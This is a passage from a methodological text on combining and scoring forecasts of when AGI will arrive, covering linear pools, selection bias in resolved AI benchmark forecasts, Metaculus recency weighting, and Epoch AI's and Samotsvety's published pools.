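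An expected slowdown in spending is not necessarily a reason to lower a trend forecaster's weight at longer horizons. A careful forecaster knows that spending will slow down and will already have flattened the later part of the curve. Lowering the weight as well would count the same doubt twice. Before changing a weight by horizon, an analyst should check whether the forecaster has already allowed for the slowdown. If so, the weight should stay as it is.

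If the forecaster has not allowed for it, correcting the curve is cleaner than changing the weights. Suppose A's projection is reasonable up to 2030 but relies on impossible spending afterwards. The analyst can keep A's 60% for 2030 and use B's hazard for the next five years. A's corrected curve reaches 62% by 2035 instead of 75%. Pooling it with B at the original weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives 50% by 2030 and 53% by 2035. The pooled probability still rises over time, the pool still updates as before, and others can easily see and dispute the correction.

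The same method helps with forecasts that end early. If a platform asks only about dates up to 2035, its curve has to be extended for a pool that runs to 2060. Using the other forecasters' average hazard after 2035 keeps the platform's information about earlier dates without adding any about later ones.

For most pools of AI timelines, a linear pool with constant weights is therefore the best choice. It always gives a valid curve, shifts towards later forecasts as time passes without the milestone, and doesn't require a separate record of errors for each horizon. With five forecasters and four horizons, separate weights would require estimating 16 numbers instead of four, with no data for the most distant horizons.

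The weights are constant only along a curve made on one day. If 2030 passes without AGI and the analyst keeps using the forecasts from the example, A's starting weight in the new pool should drop from 80% to 64%. Conditioning each old forecast on AGI not having arrived and then pooling with the original weights would give a 31% chance of AGI in the next five years, instead of the 26% that the original pool implied. If A and B publish new forecasts in 2030, the analyst should pool those instead, but A's failure to foresee the delay is still a reason to give A a starting weight below 80%.

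## Finding errors to learn from before the milestone arrives

Nobody can yet calculate the full error of an AGI forecast, but many forecasts on narrower questions about AI have resolved. An analyst can use the errors in those forecasts to set weights or to correct a mistake that most forecasters share. Either use can go badly wrong, because the forecasts that have resolved so far aren't a representative sample of all those made.

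### The record so far

The oldest of these records comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 people made forecasts about threats to humanity and related trends. Some were experts in fields such as AI and climate change, and others were *superforecasters*, people with proven records on earlier forecasting questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have known outcomes. More recent forecasts from the institute's monthly panel appear in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

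Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores a survey by the website AI Digest, in which 421 people, mostly early in AI careers, made forecasts for the end of 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) checks the group's own scenario, AI 2027, which describes very fast progress. A selection of the results:

| Forecasters | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Progress was |
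|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | Yes, in July 2025 | Faster |
| Experts, 2022 | The same | 8.6% | Yes, in July 2025 | Faster |
| AI Digest survey | FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | As forecast |
| AI Digest survey | SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Slower |
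| AI Digest survey | Cybench (hacking contests), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Faster |
| AI Digest survey | Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Faster |
| AI 2027 | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Slower |
| Panel experts, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro Hard (difficult programming), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Faster |
| Panel experts, spring 2026 | Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | At least 3.1 hours by May | Probably faster |

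The tournament also had questions on three language-model benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. Both superforecasters and experts expected lower scores than the models achieved. Superforecasters gave the actual results probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, and experts gave them 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on LiveCodeBench soon after the survey closed, on problems from the third quarter of 2025. The median expert had forecast that score for the end of 2030, so this looks like a miss of about five years. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the best earlier models had each solved one. With so few problems, a score of 33% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so the size of the miss is uncertain even if its direction is clear.

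The last row concerns the task length that METR calls a time horizon. It stood at 1.5 hours when the panel's survey opened on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year (3 hours) and close to the experts'. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, according to this update, the best models can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If models succeed at tasks of that length half the time, the result doesn't settle a question about 80% success.

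The ESPAI also covers narrower milestones. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the 2023 round gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to download and fine-tune a language model on its own by 2028. That has probably happened. RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning tasks that includes fine-tuning an old language model, gives human experts a score of 1. Epoch AI reports that an AI system scored 1.13 in 2025, on five of the seven tasks. Arrival around 2025 is consistent with a forecast of at least 50% by 2028. Another milestone in the same group is for AI to produce a song that nobody can tell from a popular musician's new one. It has no agreed test, so two judges could date it years apart.

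Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports a much larger error. In the December 2024 round of the ESPAI, the median researcher expected AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems (seven famous problems in mathematics) in about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026. If the proof is correct, the error is −28 years, but Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

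AI 2027 mostly missed in the other direction. The AI Futures Project estimates that progress on its measurable predictions for 2025 was about 65% as fast as forecast. The project averaged within categories first because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Averaging all 15 directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. A drawing mistake in the project's published chart also affects the comparison. METR's 80% task length grew at 0.66 times the rate shown on the chart, but at 1.04 times the rate the project's model implied.

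AI 2027 also told one detailed story rather than giving a probability distribution. One of the scenario's authors says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its timeline was close to the lead author's median when they began writing. Todd describes it as the most likely path rather than the median one. Progress that lags behind such a scenario is therefore weaker evidence against its authors' probabilities than it seems.

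The direction of the errors also depends on what one measures. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, compares forecasts with records of real work inside OpenAI and Google. On his figures, AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Task lengths projected from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, and AI 2027's are more than 100 times as long. Part of this gap arises because METR measures tasks by how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and a specialist can be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold correction would leave the benchmark projections three or four times too long. HLMI concerns real tasks, so these errors are more relevant to timeline forecasters, but there are only a few months of data, all from the companies themselves.

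### Why the errors that arrive first mislead

Suppose a forecaster makes predictions about 100 milestones. Each has the same chance of arriving in any year in which it is still open, and a median wait of ten years. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated. The chance that a given milestone arrives within five years is

1 − 2^(−5/10) = 29%

After five years, about 29 of the milestones have happened. All of them came at least five years before the forecast date, so every known error is negative and every resolved forecast looks too late. The other 71 forecasts don't appear in the record at all. The bias fades very slowly:

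| Years since the forecasts | Milestones that have happened | Average error of those |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29% | −7.6 years |
| 10 | 50% | −5.6 years |
| 20 | 75% | −2.2 years |
| 30 | 88% | +0.1 years |
| No limit | 100% | +4.4 years |

(The last figure is positive because waiting times have a long late tail. The median error over all 100 milestones is zero.)

Someone who took the five-year record at face value might shift every forecast 7.6 years earlier, reducing the median wait from 10 years to 2.4. The shifted forecasts would give each milestone a 76% chance of arriving within five years, but the true chance is 29%.

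Yes-or-no questions with a deadline have the same problem. "Will AI do this within ten years?" can resolve as yes on any day but as no only at the deadline. If the 100 milestones were questions of this kind, the forecaster would give each a 50% chance. After five years, 29 would have resolved, all as yes, and the forecaster would seem to have badly underestimated AI.

Some of this affects Todd's October 2026 comparison, which includes many forecasts for the end of that year. A forecast counts as a miss once the benchmark score passes it, but one that is too high can't count as a miss until the year is over. His largest misses are too big for this to explain. He forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% in September 2026.

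Lists of failed predictions have the opposite bias. *2025 in AI predictions* rates Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025 as mostly false, and Victor Taelin's claim that the company HOC would have AGI by the end of 2025 as false. A list limited to dates that have already passed can include people who predicted too early a date, but not people whose predicted dates are still ahead and will turn out to be too late.

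Questions about a quantity on a fixed day avoid both problems. There would be a best FrontierMath score to check at the end of 2025 whether progress was fast or slow. The AI Digest survey and the tournament's benchmark questions are therefore better evidence of bias than the gold medal, which could enter the record early only if it was won early.

### Scoring the open forecasts too

For milestones themselves, the remedy is to give every forecast a score, including those still open. Let *f*(*t*) be the forecaster's probability density at time *t*, which is the rate per year at which their curve rises there, and let *S*(*s*) be their probability that the milestone has not happened by *s*, the day of scoring. Then

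score = ln *f*(*t*) if the milestone happened at time *t*

score = ln *S*(*s*) if it is still open

Higher scores are better. If a milestone is still open at *s*, we know only that its date is later than *s*, and *S*(*s*) is the probability the forecaster gave to that. A forecast of "never" needs no special treatment, because *S*(*s*) includes the probability of "never".

On the 100 milestones, the calibrated forecaster and someone who has "corrected" the median wait to 2.4 years get these scores after five years:

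| Median wait | Average score, the 29 that happened | Average score, all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | −2.83 | −1.07 |
| 2.4 years | −1.92 | −1.58 |

With the open milestones left out, the worse forecaster wins easily. Including them reverses the result.

The same approach can estimate the true rate. The 29 milestones that arrived took an average of 2.4 years, and the 71 others have been open for five years each, for a total of about 423 years. Dividing 29 arrivals by 423 years gives a hazard of 6.9% a year, or a median wait of ten years. The precision of this estimate depends on the number of arrivals rather than the number of forecasts. With 29 independent arrivals, the standard error is about 19% of the estimated hazard, and with four it is 50%.

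A density depends heavily on the curve fitted between a forecaster's stated points, so it is safer to score the probability the forecaster gave to the calendar year of arrival. Scores can't be compared between people who forecast different milestones, because some milestones are easier to date than others.

Scoring the curve as yes-or-no questions at several dates is easier to explain. An analyst picks the dates in advance, waits for each one to pass, and calculates the Brier score of the forecaster's probability that the milestone would arrive by then. The blog's 25% for AGI by 2027 would score 0.0625 if that year passed without AGI. If AGI arrived in 2026, the analyst should still wait for each later date before scoring its probability, because scoring them all at once would again fill the record with early arrivals.

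Scoring forecasts at only one date can favour the wrong person. *2025 in AI predictions* also lists Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that one family of OpenAI models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. That didn't happen, so his Brier score was 0.36, while a sceptic who said 1% would have scored almost zero. Suppose McLau had also given a 75% chance that some AI system would solve one by 2026, the sceptic had given 2%, and OpenAI's proof holds. Their 2026 scores would be 0.06 and 0.96, and McLau would have the better score over the two years.

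An analyst shouldn't use the survival score for AGI itself to adjust a linear pool that already updates as time passes. In the earlier example, five years without AGI had already cut one forecaster's weight from 50% to 27%, so using the score as well would count those years twice.

### Whether near-term accuracy carries over

One purpose of the tournament was to test whether people who forecast the near term accurately hold particular views about the long term. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100, none of them statistically significant.

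This doesn't show that accurate forecasters are no better at long-range forecasting, because nobody knows what will have happened by 2100. It does show how little weighting by accuracy would change the result. If the weights are scaled so that their average is 1, then

weighted average − simple average = covariance of weights and forecasts

If accuracy is uncorrelated with the long-range forecasts, weighting forecasters in proportion to their accuracy barely moves the average, though it could still change the shape of the pooled curve.

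The tournament's participants were also too similar for their records to separate them well. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations on the 38 questions, and the differences were not significant. Members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. A track record can therefore help to exclude careless forecasters, but it is much less useful for ranking careful ones.

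Choosing only the AI questions makes the record look far more decisive. If we treat each group as one forecaster and assume the gold medal and the three benchmarks are independent evidence, the experts' probabilities for the four outcomes multiply to about 65 times the superforecasters'. That would shift the experts' weight from 50% to 98%. But the same advances in AI probably contributed to all four results. If the results amount to one piece of evidence of typical strength, the factor is about 2.8 and the experts' weight is 74%.

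The superforecasters were closer on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, against forecasts of 320,000 from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts. Superforecasters expected less technological change than experts in both climate technology and AI, which made them more accurate on climate technology but less accurate on AI. Their AI record may therefore reflect a general expectation of slow change more than a lack of skill.

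The AI Digest survey allows a more direct comparison, because it also asked when HLMI would arrive. People who expected it before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores for 2025. Those who expected it later were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not significant. One reason such records can't settle the argument, Epoch AI suggests, is that two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about HLMI, because only one of them thinks that benchmarks track progress towards it.

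Whether accuracy on near forecasts carries over to distant ones probably depends on what the two have in common. The AI Futures Project bases its timelines partly on how fast METR's measure of task length doubles. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one author cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Going from three-hour tasks to tasks that take a working year, or 2,000 hours, requires about 9.4 doublings, which take 52 months at the old rate and 38 at the new one. A short-range error therefore directly changes the forecast date. The same author also lowered the task length he thinks an AI must handle before it can replace a company's programmers, from three years to one. Even if his doubling times are accurate, no benchmark result can yet show whether that judgement is right.

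Evidence from other fields is mixed. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The platforms' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Forecasts that are well calibrated on average may therefore not be well calibrated on AI, especially over decades, since the study's questions concerned events hours to years ahead.

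The next set of tournament questions resolves in 2030, when we can first compare short-range accuracy with accuracy over about eight years. One question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would multiply the odds in favour of the experts by nine, but a no would multiply the odds in favour of the superforecasters by only 0.99/0.91, or 1.09. Even after five more years, we may have learned very little about which group to trust for 2050.

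### Substitutes for a record

A forecaster's record on unrelated questions is the easiest substitute to find. It can show whether their 10% forecasts come true about 10% of the time, and whether they update when they should. But this skill may not extend to new kinds of question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. AI systems did significantly worse about a year earlier, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them on conditional questions (what will happen if some other event happens first). AGI forecasts are even less like the questions in a typical record, so that record justifies only a small change from equal weights.

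Another approach, *reciprocal scoring*, scores people on how well they predict other forecasters. Two separate groups answer a question that nobody can resolve for decades, and each person earns a reward for predicting the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to think carefully, the best strategy is to think carefully too. The score is available as soon as both groups have answered.

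Reciprocal scores measure agreement, though, so they can't detect an error that everyone shares. If both groups' median forecast for AGI is 2050, someone who predicts 2050 gets a perfect score whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2090. A person with good evidence that the others lack also has an incentive to leave it out of their answer, since it won't affect the other group's median.

According to a summary in the Longterm Wiki, participants in the 2022 tournament who were better at predicting each other's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk. Accuracy on resolved questions had no such relationship. Weighting participants by how well they predicted each other's forecasts would therefore have lowered the tournament's average risk estimate, while weighting them by their accuracy on resolved questions would have left it about the same.

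A forecast of what other people will say is also easy to mistake for a probability of the event. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute first presented its monthly panel's answers about a scenario of rapid AI progress as ordinary probabilities. After criticism, it changed the wording to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose that scenario as the closest match to the state of AI in 2030. A person could be almost certain that 23% will choose it and still think the scenario has a 5% chance of coming true. The panel's AGI question also depends on what panelists will say, so anyone using it in a pool should note the difference.

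When no useful score exists, an analyst can set the weights by judging how each forecaster worked, for instance whether they used the latest data and gave probabilities rather than a single date. It helps to judge the method before looking at the predicted date, because people tend to find more faults in arguments whose conclusions they dislike. Giving one forecaster modestly more weight has a modest effect on the average. If one forecaster says 60% and four others average 20%, equal weights give 28%, and counting the first forecaster twice gives 33%.

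### Correcting a bias that everyone shares

Since no set of weights removes a bias that all forecasters share, correcting one means moving the combined forecast itself.

For dates, the simplest correction treats the error as a difference in pace. If progress runs at *k* times the forecast pace, a milestone forecast for year *t*, in a forecast made in year *s*, should arrive in year

*s* + (*t* − *s*)/*k*

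A forecast made in 2025 for 2035 becomes 2040 if *k* is 0.65, and about 2032 if *k* is 1.5. The analyst corrects a whole curve by applying the formula to the date at each probability level. This moves the curve and widens or narrows it, but leaves the chance of "never" unchanged.

The AI Futures Project did something like this with AI 2027. At 65% of the forecast pace, the scenario's takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence moves from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group then allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

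The next errors were in the opposite direction. The project's timelines had grown longer during 2025, but its next update reported that coding progress over the previous three to five months had been faster than expected, and it shortened the forecasts. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened them slightly more. Todd estimates that the overall pace by then was 70% to 90% of AI 2027's. On Redwood Research's blog, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered its author's probability of early automation because progress in 2025 had not been unusually fast. A later post there, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, reports that several new models in a row did better than expected. Anyone who had lengthened all AI timelines by the full 2025 error would have moved them in the wrong direction just before forecasters began to shorten theirs.

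Every such correction relies on the last error repeating. If the bias will either repeat or disappear, correcting for all of it has a lower expected squared error than doing nothing when the probability of repetition is above 50%. If the bias will either repeat or reverse to the same size in the opposite direction, that probability has to be above 75%. In general, the best correction is the average bias one expects in the next forecasts. With a 75% chance of repetition and a 25% chance of reversal, that is half of the last error.

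The case for correcting a past error is much stronger when the error's cause is known and still present. The AI Digest survey gave its participants a starting figure of $4.7 billion for the AI companies' revenue, but part of that figure was out of date, and the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. If participants multiplied the starting figure by an expected growth rate, the right one would have raised their median forecast from $16 billion to about $22 billion, closing 40% of the gap to the actual $30.4 billion. An analyst who finds the same stale figure in a new forecast can correct it without guessing about anyone's psychology. The rest of the gap came from revenue growing 4.8 times in a year, and there is no comparable reason to expect that to happen again.

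Adjusting a new forecast for a past error is a mistake if the forecaster has already fixed the error or if the error was never in the model. The AI Futures Project's chart made its predicted growth in task lengths look too fast, but the model behind the chart was nearly on pace and needed no adjustment. Todd writes that he had given too little weight to the faster trend after 2024 and had misread how benchmark scores grow. He fixed both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate. Shifting his new forecasts by the size of his old errors would correct for the same mistakes twice.

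Using the benchmark errors to bring AGI forecasts forward also assumes that forecasters who underestimate test scores underestimate progress on the work those tests are meant to represent. Judging by Naam's figures, benchmark-based projections of real work may instead be too fast. It is therefore better to publish the uncorrected pool as the main result, alongside a corrected version that gives the value of *k* and the reason for it. Readers who don't expect the last error to repeat can then ignore the corrected version.

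## Judging published combined forecasts

Most readers only see timeline forecasts after someone else has combined them into a single year, and such years can differ widely even within one publication. In Epoch AI's 2023 review of timeline forecasts, the combined forecast from models reached 50% in 2089, and the one from people's judgements reached 50% in 2045. Six questions help to judge a year like this:

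1. Do all the forecasts in the pool answer the same question?
2. Did the publisher average probabilities, odds or dates?
3. Is the result a mean or a median?
4. Who chose the weights?
5. How much do the sources depend on one another?
6. How does the publisher show the spread?

The table gives short answers for Metaculus's AGI questions, Epoch AI's two pools, and Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong contest records.

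| | Metaculus | Epoch AI, models | Epoch AI, judgements | Samotsvety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Averaged | Users' curves | Probabilities | Odds | Odds |
| Mean or median | Median date of the pooled curve | Mean | Geometric mean | Geometric mean |
| Weights | A formula that favours recent forecasts | Chosen by eight staff members | Chosen by the same eight | Equal |
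| Dependence | Users read one another's comments | Three models use computing trends | Sources read one another | All from one team |
| Spread | Middle half | 10% and 90% dates | 10% and 90% dates | 10% and 90% dates |

### Metaculus and the newest forecasts

On 26 July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was August 2028 for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* and October 2032 for the question about the first "general" AI system, which uses a stricter definition that includes robotic skills. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours argues in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that this definition is both too strict and too loose. A system could do most remote jobs without meeting it, because robotics lags behind other kinds of AI, and another system could meet it but be unable to do most of those jobs. Neither Metaculus date can be used as a forecast of HLMI.

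When Metaculus combines forecasts, it uses only the latest one from each user. It numbers these from oldest to newest and gives forecast number *n* a weight proportional to *e*^√*n*. On a yes-or-no question, the site reports the weighted median probability. On a date question, it combines the users' curves into one weighted curve and reports the date at which that curve reaches 50%. The published median date, like ESPAI's 2047, is therefore the median of the combined curve, not the middle one of the users' individual dates.

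This formula favours new forecasts far more than the phrase "weighted by recency" suggests. With about 1,900 forecasters, as there were for the October 2032 date, the newest 60 or so forecasts have half the weight and the newest 190 have nine tenths. The weighted forecasts are equivalent to about 170 equally weighted ones, or fewer if forecasters share errors. A few dozen people reacting to the same news can therefore move the date. The median was April 2033 on 26 February 2026, according to a copy in Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised*, and September 2032 on 15 March.

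Users can move the combined date without changing their own forecasts. Metaculus lets them "reaffirm" an old forecast, which resubmits the same numbers as a new one. If someone halfway down the queue of 1,900 does this, the weight of their forecast grows by a factor of about 350,000. Whoever answered last gets the most weight, so users don't count equally, contrary to a reader's complaint quoted in *Metaculus and medians*. The reader objects that a random user counts as much as an expert, who can't back a confident forecast with a larger stake.

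Favouring new forecasts improved accuracy on the 899 resolved questions discussed earlier. On ordinary questions, Metaculus also limits old forecasts' influence by withdrawing each one after 10% of the question's lifetime, unless the user renews it or changes this setting. But the general AI question opened in August 2020 and closes in December 2199, so 10% of its lifetime is about 18 years. A forecast made in July 2026 would stay in the pool until 2044, more than eleven years after the median date.

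Metaculus also tried a model, the Metaculus Prediction, that weighted users by skill and corrected their calibration. On questions that resolved in 2021, its Brier score was 0.107, against 0.108 for the ordinary community forecast. Metaculus retired it in November 2024. If a platform with so many resolved questions gained only 0.001 that year, skill weights are unlikely to help much on a question with no outcomes.

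Metaculus shows the spread as the range between the 25% and 75% dates. For its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), this range ran from November 2027 to December 2041 in an August 2025 copy. The pool gave a 50% chance of a date outside this range, which is easy to mistake for one that almost certainly contains the true date. In the same copy, the pool gave only 1.4% to all dates after 2199, including "never". The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, by contrast, gave a 20% chance that there would be no agreement by 2100 that AGI exists. The two forecasts differ in both the question and the people who answered it. 80,000 Hours suspects that the Metaculus question attracts people who are unusually interested in AI.

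### When the date moves but nobody changes their mind

A change in a published median looks like a change of opinion, but it can come entirely from people joining and leaving. Suppose five people give dates in one year, and two of them have been replaced by the next:

| Forecaster | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2030 | 2030 |
| B | 2034 | 2034 |
| C | 2040 | 2040 |
| D | 2050 | left |
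| E | 2060 | left |
| F | not yet a member | 2031 |
| G | not yet a member | 2033 |
| Median | 2040 | 2033 |

The median moves seven years earlier, although A, B and C give the same dates as before. Even if all three had moved their dates two years later, the new median would still be 2033. A headline saying that forecasters had moved their dates earlier would then be wrong about every continuing member.

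The Metaculus documentation has an even smaller example. Three users give probabilities of 80%, 60% and 20%, so the median is 60%. When the user at 60% withdraws, the median drops to 50%.

The membership of the real question has changed a great deal:

| Copy from | Median | Middle half | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2039 | | 314 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 | 1,499 |
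| August 2025 | July 2032 | November 2027 to December 2041 | 1,741 |
| October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 | about 1,800 |
| July 2026 | October 2032 | | about 1,900 |

Between February and August 2025, the median date moved more than two years later and Metaculus gained 242 forecasters. If none of the earlier forecasters had updated, the newcomers would have had about 95% of the weight, so newcomers with later dates could account for the whole change. The earlier forecasters may instead have changed their minds after a disappointing few months. The published medians are consistent with either explanation.

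The same doubt applies to the best-known chart of this question, which 80,000 Hours uses to show the expected wait for AGI falling from 50 years to five. Much of that fall probably reflects a real change of opinion, since surveys of other people also shifted toward earlier dates. But only a small group answered in 2020, and the newest few hundred forecasters now have nearly all the weight. The chart's caption also calls the figure a mean, while the article's text calls the same 50-year starting point a median.

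Comparing only people who answered both times fixes this. In the example, the median of A, B and C is 2034 in both years, which is correct because none of them changed their forecast. People who keep answering may differ from those who stop, so this comparison measures changes of mind rather than the best current forecast. A platform could publish everyone's combined forecast as its current estimate and the continuing members' combined forecast to show the trend.

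### Epoch AI's weights for models and people

Epoch AI's review is now mainly of historical interest because its sources date from early 2023 or before. It is still an unusually useful example because it lists each source's probabilities and each staff member's weights, so readers can redo the calculation.

Eight staff members rated how far they trusted each of five models. The highest-rated was the biological anchors model. The next, *semi-informative priors*, treats the years of AI research so far as failed attempts and asks how likely the next attempts are to succeed. The other three extrapolate from past changes in the pace of economic growth, from the rate of major discoveries in AI, and from progress towards simulating a human brain. Epoch AI averaged the staff members' weights and used them in a linear pool:

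| Model | Weight | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 0.50 | 8% | 47% | 78% |
| Semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 6% | 11% | 20% |
| Changes in economic growth | 0.16 | 3% | 8% | 21% |
| Rate of discoveries | 0.03 | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| Brain simulation | 0.03 | 1% | 25% | 88% |
| Weighted mean of these rows | | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Published pool | | 8% | 27% | 54% |

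The last two rows should match, but they differ by two or three percentage points. The published 8% by 2030 can't be the weighted mean of the models' own probabilities, because only one of them is as high as 8%. Epoch AI probably pooled gamma curves fitted to the models' figures rather than the figures themselves. The gap is small, but it means the 8% partly reflects the fitted curves.

The weights matter much more. The chance by 2050 would be about 41% using the weights of the staff member who trusted biological anchors most, and about 16% using those of the person who trusted it least. The published 27% is an average over colleagues who disagreed strongly about which models to believe, although it looks like one organisation's view.

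Epoch AI warns that the models' combined date depends even more on the pooling method than on the weights. The linear pool reaches 50% in 2089. The weighted median of the models' own 50% dates would fall between 2052 and 2064, because biological anchors has half the weight and reaches 50% in 2052. The linear pool is later because the other models assign so little probability to AGI this century.

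Epoch AI averaged probabilities because it treated each weight as the chance that a model's assumptions are true. That requires the assumptions to be mutually exclusive, and they aren't. Semi-informative priors deliberately ignores most of what is known about AI, while biological anchors uses more of it, so both can be sound for the evidence they use. The brain simulation model forecasts when people could simulate a brain, not when AGI will arrive, and other methods could produce AGI long before then. The weights measure trust in the models, as Epoch AI itself describes them, and the 2089 date summarizes that trust rather than the probability of a single event.

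For judgements, Epoch AI averaged odds because it reasoned that each forecaster had already considered all the evidence. It included Samotsvety (weight 0.40), Metaculus (0.23), Ajeya Cotra (0.17), the writer Holden Karnofsky (0.12) and the 2022 ESPAI (0.08). The result was 25% by 2030, 57% by 2050 and 88% by 2100. Averaging probabilities with the same weights would also give 57% by 2050, so the choice of method doesn't explain why the dates from judgements were so much earlier than those from models.

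One of the five curves, Karnofsky's, gives a 24% chance of transformative AI by 2030, a figure he never stated. He had put the chance at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Epoch AI could not fit a curve to "more than 10%", so it used only the last two figures and warned that the curve would miss important parts of his view. Replacing the 24% with 8% would lower the pooled chance by 2030 by about three percentage points.

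### Samotsvety's eight forecasters

Eight members of Samotsvety forecast when an AI system would pass an adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to tell the system from a person in the top 5% who can consult experts. This is a demanding test of conversation, but it includes no robotic tasks. 80,000 Hours lists the forecast under the Metaculus definition, which does include them. Averaging the Samotsvety and Metaculus dates from that table would therefore combine forecasts of different milestones.

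Epoch AI fitted a curve to each of the eight forecasts and took the geometric mean of the odds, which gave 28% by 2030, 60% by 2050 and 89% by 2100, with a median of 2043. These figures differ slightly from the team's own pool, but both are versions of the same forecast and should count as one.

The team's record is a good reason to take its forecast seriously, but that record comes from near-term events. Epoch AI's staff gave the team's forecast five times the weight of ESPAI, which had 738 respondents. If errors have a correlation of 0.5, the team's eight forecasters count as about 1.8 independent forecasters and ESPAI's 738 as about two. The difference in sample size then matters little, and the weight depends on how much better the team's judgement is.

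Samotsvety's previous forecast, from September 2022, had much later dates. According to Epoch AI, a large part of the change came from the forecasters relying less on broad historical comparisons and more on models of AI progress such as biological anchors. That may have been an improvement, but the new date didn't independently confirm those models. A pool that combines Samotsvety's forecast with biological anchors counts some of the same reasoning twice.

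The pooled curve runs from 10% in 2024 to 90% in 2104. Without the eight individual curves, a reader can't tell how much of that 80-year range comes from disagreement within the team.

### Dashboards and copied questions

Dashboards put several platforms' forecasts on one chart. The AGI Timelines Dashboard, for example, shows "median year predictions" from Metaculus and the prediction markets Manifold and Kalshi, according to a February 2026 copy in the Longterm Wiki. It includes Metaculus's date for weakly general AI.

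Plotting forecasts as separate lines on one chart is useful, but their average can be meaningless. In April 2026, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a market that copies Metaculus's general AI question and its criteria, showed an expected date of about May 2036. Averaging this with the Metaculus dates of August 2028 and October 2032 gives the middle of 2032. This average mixes two milestones, combines medians with a mean, and counts one question twice, so its closeness to October 2032 does not support that date.

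Comparing one forecast's mean with another's median can reverse which forecast looks later. Manifold's 2036 is a mean, which a long late tail pulls later, while the August 2025 Metaculus figure of July 2032 is a median. The gap of almost four years therefore doesn't show that Manifold's traders expected AGI later than Metaculus users did. A rough calculation puts the mean of the Metaculus curve at about 2036 or later, so the traders may have expected AGI no later than the Metaculus users, or even earlier. The calculation spreads the probability evenly within each of the first three quarters of the distribution and puts the last quarter as early as the published figures allow. Manifold's scale also stops at 2100, which limits how far very late dates can pull its mean.

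Before using a dashboard's average, a reader should check which questions it includes and whether each platform supplies a mean or a median. The AGI Timelines Dashboard lets visitors download its data, so they can leave out questions that don't match and combine the rest by a rule they know.

### Why agreement between pools is weak evidence

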